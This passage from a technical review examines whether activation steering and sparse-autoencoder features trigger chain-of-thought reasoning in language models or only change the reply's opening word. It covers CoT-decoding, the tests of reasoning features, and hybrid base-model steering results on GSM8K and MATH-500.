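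A word and its vector could reach similar totals by solving different problems, and the tables don't show whether they do. But on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simpler word problems, each vector moves Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the same direction as its word. The model gets 64.7% right from the question alone. "First" lowers this to 57.4%, and the vector that makes the model write "First" lowers it to 56.0%. "To" raises it to 68.3%, and the matching SAE feature raises it to 70.8%. The SAE feature's 2.5-point lead over "To" shrinks to 1.1 points on raw accuracy. The largest lead of a vector over its word in the mathematics results is 2.6 points, or 2.2 on raw accuracy, for Gemma-2-2B's mean-difference vector over "If" on ASDIV, a set of 2,306 elementary-school problems. Even there, the vector's raw accuracy of 46.1% was below the 49.1% that the model got from the question alone.

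Xie concludes that SAE features mostly steer mathematical reasoning better than mean-difference vectors. Much of that advantage seems to come from the opening word. On SVAMP, the SAE feature beats the mean-difference vector by 14.8 points in Gemma-2-9B, and opening with "to" beats opening with "First" by 10.9 points without steering.

### Following less likely first tokens

Earlier evidence suggested that a different opening is enough to start chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) changed how the program picks the first token, without changing the prompt or the activations.

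Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Given only a question and "A:", a base model decoded this way tends to write an answer without any reasoning. Wang and Zhou instead take the ten most likely first tokens, start one reply from each, and continue each reply greedily. In one of their questions, Kylar wants 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The correct total is $64. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered $60. Replies that began with "Kylar" and "If" also went straight to $60. After "We", the tenth most likely first token, the model wrote that it could calculate the price of 16 glasses, subtracted the discount and got $64.

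The method, which they call CoT-decoding, then has to find the good reply among the ten. It uses the model's confidence in the answer:

Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (p₁ − p₂)

Δ is the average of p₁ − p₂ over the tokens of the answer, where p₁ is the probability of the most likely token and p₂ that of the runner-up. If the answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.98 against 0.01 and 0.97 against 0.02, the differences are 0.97 and 0.95, and Δ is 0.96. In the Kylar example, Δ was 0.03 for the greedy answer and 0.99 for the answer that came after the steps. Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that, for 88% of the questions, the one with the highest Δ among the ten replies contained a chain of thought.

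On all of GSM8K, CoT-decoding raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of its instruction-tuned version. Mistral-7B's rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. The gains were also large on a task that requires recalling only one fact, whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. Mistral's accuracy there rose from 35% to 66%. PaLM-2 Large answered "odd" for Nicolas Cage by default, but correctly answered "even" when it started with "1964".

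These gains come partly from the method's ten attempts and its rule for choosing between them, not only from the first word. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large scored 44% with greedy decoding. When Wang and Zhou ranked the ten replies by answer confidence, it scored 72%, and when they ranked them by overall probability, it scored 37%. But extra attempts did little without a forced change of opening. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples scored 40.6% on the full set, because most samples opened the same way and went straight to an answer.

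The confidence figures are weak evidence against the location claim. The model's confidence in its answer seems low before it writes the steps and high afterwards. But in the Kylar example, it has already written "64" at the end of the calculation by the time it states the answer, so the high confidence may come mostly from copying. A chain with a mistake in it could produce equally confident wrong answers.

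CoT-decoding helped less as problems got longer. On a task that requires tracking a coin through several possible flips, PaLM-2 Large improved from 70% to 94% with two flips but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou report that correct reasoning chains were common when a solution took one or two steps but hard to find when it took three or more. They think worked examples on such tasks teach the model a procedure rather than just bring out one it already has. This fits Xie's results, where eight worked examples outperformed every opening word and steering vector tested.

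*Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) adopts Wang and Zhou's interpretation in its review of the method. It describes reasoning paths as already present among the replies a model could give, but hidden by always taking the most likely token. This makes the trigger claim less surprising, because if one of the model's ten most likely openings already leads to the worked solution, an intervention only needs to move that opening to the top.

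### The first-word explanation

The deflationary argument is that the vector only has to change the reply's opening word. Suppose a model gives a bare number a 50% chance of opening the reply and "Since" a 30% chance. Xie ran the models at or close to temperature zero, where the program nearly always picks the most likely token, so the model writes the number. If a vector lowers the number's chance to 40% and raises that of "Since" to 45%, this small shift is enough to make the reply begin with "Since". In the model's training text, a sentence that starts this way usually gives a reason before a result, so the model goes on to write steps without further steering.

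The first-word explanation accounts for why the steering could fade so quickly, why the opening words matched the vectors, and why different vectors could trigger steps. The cosine similarity between the SAE feature and the mean-difference vector was only 0.35 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.22 in Gemma-2-2B, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. If there is a single reasoning direction, this small overlap still needs explaining. Under the first-word explanation, the vectors differ because they favour different words.

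There is also a mathematical reason to expect that a vector can stand in for a word. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove a result for a single attention head with everything else held fixed. Under mild conditions, changing the activation of the last prompt token can give exactly the same head output as adding another token to the prompt. The required change depends on the prompt and on the token attending to it, and they don't claim that the match extends to a whole model generating text freely.

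A defender of the mode claim can accept all of Xie's numbers, because the word "First" also passes through the network and might put the model into the same internal state as the vector. Forcing the word would then be another way to switch on the mode, alongside prompts and vectors. The differences between words make this explanation less attractive. If "First" and "to" both switched on one general reasoning mode, it would be odd for one to lower accuracy on SVAMP by seven points and the other to raise it by almost four. The defender would have to say that the word also affects how well the reasoning goes once it has started, which is possible but means that the word itself explains much of the result.

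A better objection is that Xie steered late in the network, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. A vector added there has few layers left to act on and may do little except favour certain words. Vectors added in the middle may do more. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that forcing "To" as the opening word recovered about three quarters of the gain from a vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors trained at most earlier layers produced larger gains than the last-layer vector.

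### A vector that beat its own word

The best evidence against the first-word explanation comes from Xie's own tests of output formats. Xie used a mean-difference vector to make the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B answer in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, without being told to. This worked in 97.6% of cases. Every steered reply began with "fastjson", so Xie tried putting that word at the end of the prompt instead of using the vector, but this worked less well. Xie infers that the vector contains more information about JSON than the word does.

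The SAE features in the same test gave the opposite result. Steering with the best of them produced valid JSON in 43.9% of cases, while adding the word "JSON" to the prompt produced it in 67.1%. The percentages suggest a set of 82 prompts, which would make the difference 19 prompts. So although some vectors do more than a word, these features did less than a well-chosen one.

The comparison with "fastjson" is also limited in what it can show about reasoning, because Xie did not let the steering fade in the format tests. The vector acted on every token of the reply, while the word appeared once at the start. Steering throughout a reply can be expected to do more than one word at its beginning. In the mathematics tests, the steering faded almost at once and its advantage over the word nearly disappeared. To show that brief steering does more than a word, Xie would have had to add the JSON vector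 only at the first token and still beat "fastjson".

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) supports the reply with evidence from backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes something like "Wait" and reconsiders. A vector from layer 10 of the base model made the reasoning model backtrack, even though multiplying that vector by the matrix that turns activations into token scores did not give high scores to words such as "wait". Vectors from later layers did give those words high scores but were less effective at causing backtracking. The paper concludes that the layer-10 vector represents something more abstract than a word.

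However, that multiplication skips all the layers in between. A vector at layer 10 could raise the score of "Wait" indirectly, through the later layers, and the model would still backtrack because it had written "Wait". So the result shows that this vector doesn't simply encode a word, but not that it affects the reasoning apart from the words it leads to.

### The experiment that would decide it

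Brief steering can affect the rest of a reply in two ways. It can change the first word, which the model reads as it continues writing. It can also change what the model has stored about the prompt. For every token it processes, the model stores vectors called keys and values, which attention reads when the model produces later tokens. If a researcher steers the last token of the prompt, that token's stored vectors change at the later layers and stay changed. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) relies only on stored vectors. It alters the keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and adds nothing while the model writes.

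To separate the routes, a researcher would steer only the prompt and control the first word independently. In one condition, the model gets the word "Since" and no vector, so any effect must come from the text. In another, it gets the vector, but the program sets the probability of "Since" to zero at the first position, so any effect must come through the stored vectors. If steps appear only when the word does, the first-word explanation is right for that vector. If the model still writes steps when it can't open with "Since", the vector does more than make the model choose that word.

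Blocking one word is not quite enough, because the steered model could switch to "First" or "Let" and reach the same kind of continuation. A stricter test would force the steered model to begin with the token the unsteered model would have written, such as the first digit of a bare answer, and check whether it still writes out its reasoning. Another useful test would force "Since" both with and without the vector. The visible opening would then be identical, so any remaining difference in accuracy would have to come from the altered activations.

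Xie, and separately Sinii and colleagues, have forced the opening word without applying the vector. Nobody appears to have published the other half of this experiment, which would apply the vector and bar the word. The closest result came by accident in Mack's arithmetic experiment, where the steered model opened with the bare answer 80 and then wrote the steps anyway. But this is a single reply, and the vector was still acting on the model after the 80.

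More recent evidence suggests that the effect of brief steering can at least last a long time. Zhu and Zhu steered between one and five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, in four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. In one test, the models solved competition problems from MATH-500 and had to give the final answer in plain text instead of the usual box. The steering influenced the answer's format even though the model wrote its reasoning in between. An opening word such as "Sorry" easily explains a refusal, which they also tested, but it is harder to think of one that would remove the box from an answer many lines later.

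Even so, the steering could have changed the wording of the reasoning in small ways that led to a plain answer. Zhu and Zhu consider two explanations, a persistent internal state and an effect passed on through the generated text, and say their experiments do not distinguish between them.

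## An attempt to disprove reasoning features

If a vector can start a chain of thought just by changing the opening word, starting one is poor evidence for the mode claim. Better evidence would be a pattern in the activations that appears whenever the model reasons, and only then, regardless of the wording. Several research groups have reported SAE features that seem to fit. In a 2026 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Ma and colleagues designed tests to disprove such reports.

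### How researchers picked the features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from vocabulary. They compared solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that R1 used much more often and that suggest doubt, second thoughts or a change of approach. They then trained an SAE on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller reasoning model, and scored each feature by

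(share near the words)·H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

The share is the feature's fraction of all feature activity. H is 0 if the feature is active around only one of the ten words and 1 if it is equally active around all of them. A feature that makes up 0.4% of the activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.3% if H is 1, but about 0.15% if H is 0.5. Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536, read examples of text that activated each one, and judged that 46 corresponded to uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

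Steering with these features had modest effects. In a first trial on MATH-500, nine of the 46 raised accuracy by half a point or more, and eight lowered it by two to four points. Galichin and colleagues report full results for seven features. The best result on MATH-500 was 95.4%, up from 93.2%, and the best on the hardest part of GPQA was 54%, up from 50%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the best feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. This was a different feature from the one that did best on the other two sets. The seven features were chosen after the first trial on MATH-500, so some of the improvement on that set may come from selection.

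Five of the seven features also made replies longer on all three sets. In one example, the unsteered model correctly converted the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates in about 1,500 tokens. The steered model took about 2,000 tokens, checked its work in several ways and gave the same answer.

*Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* instead compares solutions written in words with solutions written in symbols. For each of 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 wrote one solution that describes the steps in sentences and another that carries them out in equations. The paper picks out the features whose mean strength differs most between the two. Features for commas and sentence breaks are about equally active in both versions, so subtracting one mean from the other removes them. But the subtraction should also remove any feature that tracks the reasoning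 itself, because both versions solve the same problem in the same way. The method favours features that distinguish prose from equations, such as one for numeric expressions.

Steering with the selected features changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.8 points across three models and four sets of problems. On GSM8K, the gains were seven to nine questions out of 300, and the researchers had used the same 300 questions to search for good features and steering strengths.

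Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, selected features by their effect on the output. They wanted to control strategies within a chain of thought, such as going back to fix a mistake or checking an answer by a second method. They first estimated how much each feature raises each token's score, and kept the features that favoured words typical of a strategy, which were 143 of 65,536 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They then steered with each candidate for 512 tokens and used GPT-4o to judge whether the result showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered continuation.

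In the final test, a panel of three language models judged that the chosen features had worked in 76% of cases on AIME problems, compared with 41% for directly raising the scores of the typical words. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had answered MATH-500 problems incorrectly, adding "wait" and letting it continue fixed 21% of the answers, and steering during the continuation increased this to 33%.

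Fang and colleagues conclude that their features encode more than keywords. In one example, raising the score of the word "another" made the model write it but go on testing values of m as before, while steering with the feature led it to look for a different approach. But the main experiments used features from the last layer. If the vector was added to that layer's output, as the notation suggests, no later layer could process it, so it could only change the scores for the next token. A feature changes the scores of the whole vocabulary, which may be why it works better than a short list of keywords, but it would still affect the reasoning only through the words the model writes.

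### Why an SAE might find the cue and miss the reasoning

Ma and colleagues turn the sparsity penalty's bias against faint components into a theorem. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as a recurring word, and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, including the phrasing and how the problem is split into steps. It varies randomly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1, and b sets its size. The SAE has ideal conditions because its dictionary contains exactly these k directions, all at right angles to each other. Without a sparsity penalty, it would reconstruct h perfectly.

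As before, the penalty takes up to λ/2 off each component. The cue pays this cost once. The varied remainder pays it in every one of its directions, and the more directions it covers, the smaller its component in each. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the remainder's squared length that survives is, on average, at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose λ/b is 0.2. If the remainder covers 100 directions, a typical component has size b/10, which equals the amount the penalty subtracts, so u is 1 and the limit is about 48%. If it covers 900, a typical component has size b/30, and only components more than three times that size remain after the subtraction, so u is 3 and the limit is about 0.3%. These limits are generous, since an exact formula in the proof gives about 15% and 0.04%. A cue as strong as the whole remainder would keep 90% of its strength in both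 cases.

The result is weaker for SAEs that keep only the K largest strengths, such as the one Fang and colleagues use, with K = 50. With 900 directions, Ma and colleagues' limit for such an SAE is 94%, although the actual share in this model would be about 30%.

A more basic limitation is the assumption that the remainder averages to zero in every direction. A defender of the mode claim would reject this, because if reasoning is a distinct internal state, activations on different pieces of reasoning should share something besides recurring words. That shared part would behave mathematically like the cue, so the SAE would keep it. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that differs from text to text, but it gives no reason to think that all reasoning does. Ma and colleagues themselves describe the theory as motivation for their experiments.

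### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues' three criteria for a reasoning feature concern its activity on reasoning, on stock phrases and on paraphrases. They used the first criterion to choose candidates. The reasoning text came from solutions to hard mathematics problems or from worked answers to general questions, and the other text came from the Pile, a large general collection. They cut all passages to 64 tokens, took each feature's highest activation in each passage, and ranked the features by

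d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / (pooled standard deviation)

The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates for that combination of model, layer and reasoning text.

To test the second criterion, they took ordinary passages and inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that had activated the feature most strongly. They tried eight ways of doing this and kept the one with the largest effect, again measured by d. They classed an effect of 0.8 or more as large, 0.5 as medium and 0.2 as small. The table gives the number of candidates in each group for some of the combinations.

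| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
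| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations and report that between 45% and 90% of candidates responded to the inserted tokens. That range matches the 14 main configurations. The other eight cover older models and other ways of ranking features, and including them widens the range to between 43% and 96%.

These percentages include small effects. Between 23% and 66% of candidates showed a large effect in the main configurations, but no more than 8% did in the two Gemma 2 models, the ones Xie steered. A small effect is weak grounds for rejecting a feature, since even a good detector of reasoning might become slightly more active at "therefore", a word that often signals reasoning.

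Ma and colleagues also report the candidates' activations for Gemma 3 12B at layer 22. The mean was 417 on ordinary passages, 550 after the insertion and 558 on real reasoning, so a few tokens produced almost the whole difference. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for the typical candidate the insertion produced only about a third of the difference, and a minority with very high activations raised the mean. Still, of the main configurations, this one had the fewest candidates that responded to inserted tokens.

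The candidate features also varied with the type of reasoning text, which is separate evidence against a single reasoning feature. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the 100 candidates from mathematics and the 100 from general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. If one internal state accompanied all reasoning, the features representing it should rank highly for both. The shared features might represent that state, but Ma and colleagues report that those they examined further also failed.

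### Counterexamples written by a model

The candidate features that did not respond to inserted tokens went through a harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects, based on the text that activated it most. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. A false positive is text without reasoning that still activates the feature. A false negative is a paraphrase of reasoning that fails to activate it. If the feature's highest activation on reasoning text was 600, a false positive had to exceed 300 and a false negative had to stay below 30.

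For example, Gemini concluded that feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B detects the phrase "First, I need to". The feature was highly active on a solution to a problem in which Olivia has 7 marbles and finds 2 more, and on a passage that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and describes crumbs from dinner. It was nearly inactive when Gemini reworded the marble solution to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", even though the new version does the same addition and gets 9.

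Ma and colleagues tested 248 features from the main configurations in this way, and none passed. Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as something other than reasoning. Forty of the 248 came from the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, at the same layer of the same model. But Ma and colleagues selected these features by their own method and don't report testing the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues identified.

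The test is strict. Gemini could write five candidates of each kind in each of ten rounds, and it needed only three successes of each kind. Suppose a feature gave the wrong result on just one in ten such texts. Over 50 attempts, it would still produce three false positives almost nine times out of ten. In practice, most features failed much sooner. Three quarters needed no more than two rounds, which allows at most ten candidates of each kind, so these features gave the wrong result often. (The appendix with these figures counts 153 features, not 248, and doesn't explain the difference.)

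Gemini may have misjudged some of the counterexamples. One supposed example of text without reasoning describes someone assembling a bookshelf who needs to determine which board goes at the bottom and decides to look for pre-drilled holes near the edge. Most people would call this reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also lose the reasoning in the original text. One passage is a plan for an answer about the ethics of AI, starting with the data used for training. What appears to be its paraphrase states only that the risks are greatest when developers collect data, so a feature that detected planning should be inactive on it.

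Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification, so the same misunderstanding of reasoning could affect all three. A useful check would be to run the procedure on a feature for something easier to define, such as text in French. If that feature also failed, the result for reasoning would mean little. Ma and colleagues report no such check. But many of the printed counterexamples are as clear as the one about the table, and doubtful cases like the bookshelf are unlikely to explain why none of the 248 features passed.

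### Steering with the candidates

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three highest-ranked features from layer 22, using the same formula as Galichin and colleagues:

x′ = x + 2·(the feature's maximum activation)·(its direction)

| Condition | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| Feature 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Feature 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

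The AIME results correspond to 8 correct answers out of 30 without steering and 6, 3 and 8 with it. A score of 8 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 14% to 44%. Even the drop from 8 to 3 could be chance. The evidence for a real effect would be strongest if the steered model failed five problems it had solved without steering and solved no new ones. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16.

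The GPQA results are more informative, but they don't show anything about reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe the steering results as minimal changes or degradations, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. The lower score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Galichin and colleagues chose a steering strength of 2 after trying values from 1 to 8 on their own model. Ma and colleagues tried only 2, which may have been too strong for Gemma.

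The prompts also included a worked example with a chain of thought, so this test could not show whether any of the features triggers written steps. Ma and colleagues treat the test as supplementary. They argue that steering results are a poor guide to what a feature represents, because the first-word explanation also applies in the middle of a reply. Steering a feature that only detects "wait" could make the model write the word and so reconsider its answer.

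### What remains of the mode claim

The results of Ma et al. are a good reason to distrust the usual evidence for reasoning features, which is a large difference in activation between reasoning and other text. Such a difference is easy to find, and in their tests it mostly came from wording. But Ma et al. looked for features that are active while a model reads existing reasoning. A feature that makes a model begin to reason might be active only briefly, at the end of the prompt, and never rank among their candidates. He et al. found their feature by comparing two kinds of prompt and then testing the effect of steering, so the insertion tests don't directly apply to it.

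Fang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference in selection matters. They compared their own method, which selects features by the tokens they promote, with Galichin and colleagues' score, which selects features by when they are active. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 61% of the features chosen by the first method could control a reasoning strategy, against 33% for the second. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52% and 27%. Activity near reasoning words is therefore a poor predictor of what steering with a feature does. This weakens the case for features chosen by their activity, but it also means that a feature could fail all of Ma and colleagues' criteria and still strongly affect how a model reasons.

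Such an effect would support the trigger claim but not the mode claim. A defender of the mode claim could instead argue that the reasoning state involves many features at once. Ma and colleagues explicitly leave this open, along with the possibilities that some features respond to both wording and reasoning, or that the model represents reasoning in a form no single direction captures. The small overlap between mathematics and general questions is equally compatible with a state involving many features and with no common state at all.

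A researcher could test the broader version with the same kind of counterexample. Wang and colleagues' classifier uses the whole activation to estimate whether a reply contains written steps. One could train a similar classifier on ordinary reasoning text and run it on many pairs like the table and the marbles. If it gave high probabilities only for the reworded solutions, it would be detecting something that single features miss. If it failed on the same texts as the single features, the evidence against the mode claim would be stronger, because the SAE could no longer explain the failure.

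## Steering a base model to reason like a trained one

If no single feature marks reasoning, that may be because reasoning consists of several behaviours, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach, each with its own direction in the activations. Reasoning training might teach a model new behaviours, or only teach it when to use behaviours the base model already has. Constantin Venhoff, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested the second possibility by steering base models with one vector per behaviour, using a reasoning model to determine when to apply each.

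### Vectors for single behaviours

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, started with models that already show reasoning behaviours such as backtracking. They steered three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's replies. They collected replies to 500 tasks, including logic puzzles and probability problems, and had GPT-4o label the passages in each reply as restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty or backtracking. In one reply to a riddle about something with cities but no houses (a map), "That might be a stretch, though" counts as uncertainty, and a sentence that begins "Wait, perhaps" and proposes a new reading of the riddle counts as backtracking.

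Distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences per reply on average, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. A larger share of their sentences backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested examples. Restating and deducing took up similar shares in both groups, so Venhoff and colleagues did not test steering for those two.

To compute the vector for each behaviour, the researchers averaged the activations on passages labelled with that behaviour, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They then rescaled the vector to the length of a typical activation. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector there would change the model's next-token predictions, and took the layer with the largest change. They skipped early layers where the vectors closely resembled the representations of single tokens. For the distilled Llama model,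 they chose layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviours.

On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made the behaviour it represents more common, and subtracting it made that behaviour rarer. Venhoff and colleagues give the size of these changes only in a chart. In their printed example, the model is asked for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. In the unsteered reply, three of the first eight labelled passages add knowledge. With the knowledge vector added, five do, and the model lists the four suits and the formula for combinations before it starts calculating. The unsteered reply also recalls the formula, but later. So in this case the vector mostly made the model recall knowledge earlier and at greater length.

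GPT-4o supplied the labels used to make the vectors and to score the results, so any tendency to label by wording affects both. If GPT-4o labels most sentences containing "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that only makes the model more likely to write "Wait" would pass the test.

### Building the hybrid

These vectors changed how often a reasoning model showed behaviors it already had. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) takes the harder case of steering a base model. In its hybrid system, the base model generates the text and a reasoning model determines which vector to apply and when.

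To avoid choosing the behaviours by hand, Venhoff and colleagues trained an SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. This SAE had only 5 to 50 features, with at most three active for any sentence, so it in effect sorts sentences into groups. In the October 2025 version, the sentences came from replies to 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, and an OpenAI model named each group after reading examples.

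For the smallest reasoning model in the current version, some of the ten categories are clearly steps in solving a problem, such as algebraic manipulation, arithmetic and stating the answer. Another, "Legal Findings and Conclusions", looks more like a topic than a type of reasoning. Doubts about whether SAE features represent reasoning matter less here, because the features only supply the categories. Venhoff and colleagues expect a list of categories written by hand to work about as well.

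The vectors themselves come from a separate training stage. In the current version, the base model reads the reasoning model's solutions to 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. At each token, the program checks whether the base model's most likely next token is the one the reasoning model wrote. Suppose the text so far is "The maximum is 1." and the reasoning model continued with "However", while the base model would most likely continue with "Therefore". This position becomes a training example. The SAE assigns it a category c from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model's activation h changes to

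h′ = h + α(h, c)·V_c

V_c is the vector for that category, and α(h, c) is a strength that a small network computes from h. Training adjusts the vectors and the network to make "However" more likely. V_c is the same for every position in its category, whatever the problem.

### One problem, step by step

Venhoff and colleagues show a solution produced by a hybrid of the base model Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a program rewards the model for correct answers and adjusts its weights to make rewarded replies more likely. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1.

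For each token, the reasoning model processes the text so far, and the SAE finds the most active category in its activation. If the system steers at this token, the small network uses the base model's activation to set the strength, and the program adds the category's vector. The base model then produces the token, which is added to the text for both models to process next. In this solution, the system steered about 12% of the tokens, using six categories.

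The hybrid begins by restating the condition and choosing to check x = 0, x = 1/2 and x = 1. This gives three inequalities:

|c| ≤ 1, |a + b + c| ≤ 1, |a/4 + b/2 + c| ≤ 1

The hybrid then turns to Python code, and the transcript shows an output of 1 for the maximum. The description of the hybrid mentions no tool for running code, so the base model probably invented this output. Next, the hybrid writes that "this seems to be an underestimation" and proposes checking by hand. It tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which satisfy all three inequalities, and adds their absolute values to get 17, the correct answer. Without steering, the base model fails on this problem.

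The hybrid doesn't prove that 17 is the maximum, though its own inequalities would be enough to do so. If f₀, f₁ and f₂ are the values at 0, 1/2 and 1, then a = 2f₀ − 4f₁ + 2f₂, so |a| is at most 8. Similarly, |b| is at most 8 and |c| is at most 1. The written solution states the right numbers without deriving them. The base model may have worked them out in its activations or remembered them from a similar problem, and a reader of the chain can't tell which.

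The numbers are also some evidence that the base model contributed real ability. A category's vector points in the same direction for every problem, so it can't contain the 8 and −8 needed for this problem. But it could easily contain a tendency to question a result and try other values, and the base model may or may not have had that tendency before.

### From 91% to 76% and 11%

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

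(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

In their October 2025 abstract, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap between the base and reasoning models while steering only 12% of tokens. The 91% was the best of ten results, from five pairs of models tested on GSM8K and MATH-500. It came from MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4%, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B 86.4%. On the same benchmark, the hybrid of Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version recovered only 3.5% of the gap. It scored 29.6%, compared with 27.8% for the base model and 79.8% for the distilled model.

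The ratio can mislead when the gap is small. On GSM8K, a hybrid based on Qwen2.5-32B recovered 81.8% of a gap of only 2.2 points. That gain of 1.8 points would be nine questions out of 500.

The ICML 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* covers nine pairs and changes the headline figures. Its abstract now reports that hybrids recover about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but only 11% for distilled models. The earlier 91% came from the QwQ-32B pair, which belongs to neither group. The October version described QwQ-32B as trained by reinforcement learning, but the new version classes it as trained by a mixture of both methods.

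Venhoff and colleagues have also changed their conclusion about distillation. In October, they suggested that it might mainly teach smaller models when to use strategies they already have. They now conclude that reinforcement learning does this and that distillation installs new mechanisms.

The table shows the share of tokens steered in the current version and the category that accounts for most of the steering on MATH-500. R1 stands for the distilled models and ORZ for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

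| Base model and reasoning model | Steered, GSM8K (%) | Steered, MATH-500 (%) | Most used category, with its share of steered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, R1 1.5B | 15.8 | 12.0 | Metacognitive self-prompts, 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R1 8B | 17.6 | 12.5 | Restating the question, 23% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1 14B | 15.0 | 12.9 | Problem restatement, 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1 32B | 23.3 | 23.4 | Evaluating expressions, 41% |
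| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ORZ 0.5B | 7.1 | 5.9 | Algebraic manipulation, 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ORZ 1.5B | 8.8 | 4.9 | Substitution and computation, 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORZ 7B | 6.9 | 5.9 | Stepwise analysis, 29% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ORZ 32B | 11.5 | 12.2 | Performing calculations, 37% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B | 28.6 | 22.7 | Arithmetic computation, 27% |

The models trained by reinforcement learning needed less steering, and their hybrids recovered more of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues also found that the vectors fit these models' next tokens much more closely, which they take as independent support for their conclusion. But both results could have a simpler cause. If a reasoning model's text stays close to what its base model would have written, the two differ less often and the differences are easier to correct. Distilled models imitate the style of R1, a different model, and a handful of vectors may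 fail to reproduce that style even if the base model has every skill involved.

Distilled models might also do worse for a practical reason. The training solutions stopped at 2,048 tokens, and models distilled from R1 tend to write at length, so the vectors may have been trained on little of their later checking. In the October results, an earlier form of the hybrid recovered 57% and 58% of the MATH-500 gap for the two largest distilled models, which suggests that the method matters. It is therefore too early to draw conclusions about what distillation adds to a model.

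### Whether the vectors import what they seem to release

The argument that base models already have the ability to reason depends on the steering vectors adding nothing of their own. Yet training fits the vectors to the reasoning model's next tokens at exactly the points where the base model would have written something else. Sinii and colleagues, who trained vectors on reward, note that researchers widely regard steering vectors as amplifying existing computations, but that view can't serve as evidence here because it is the claim in question.

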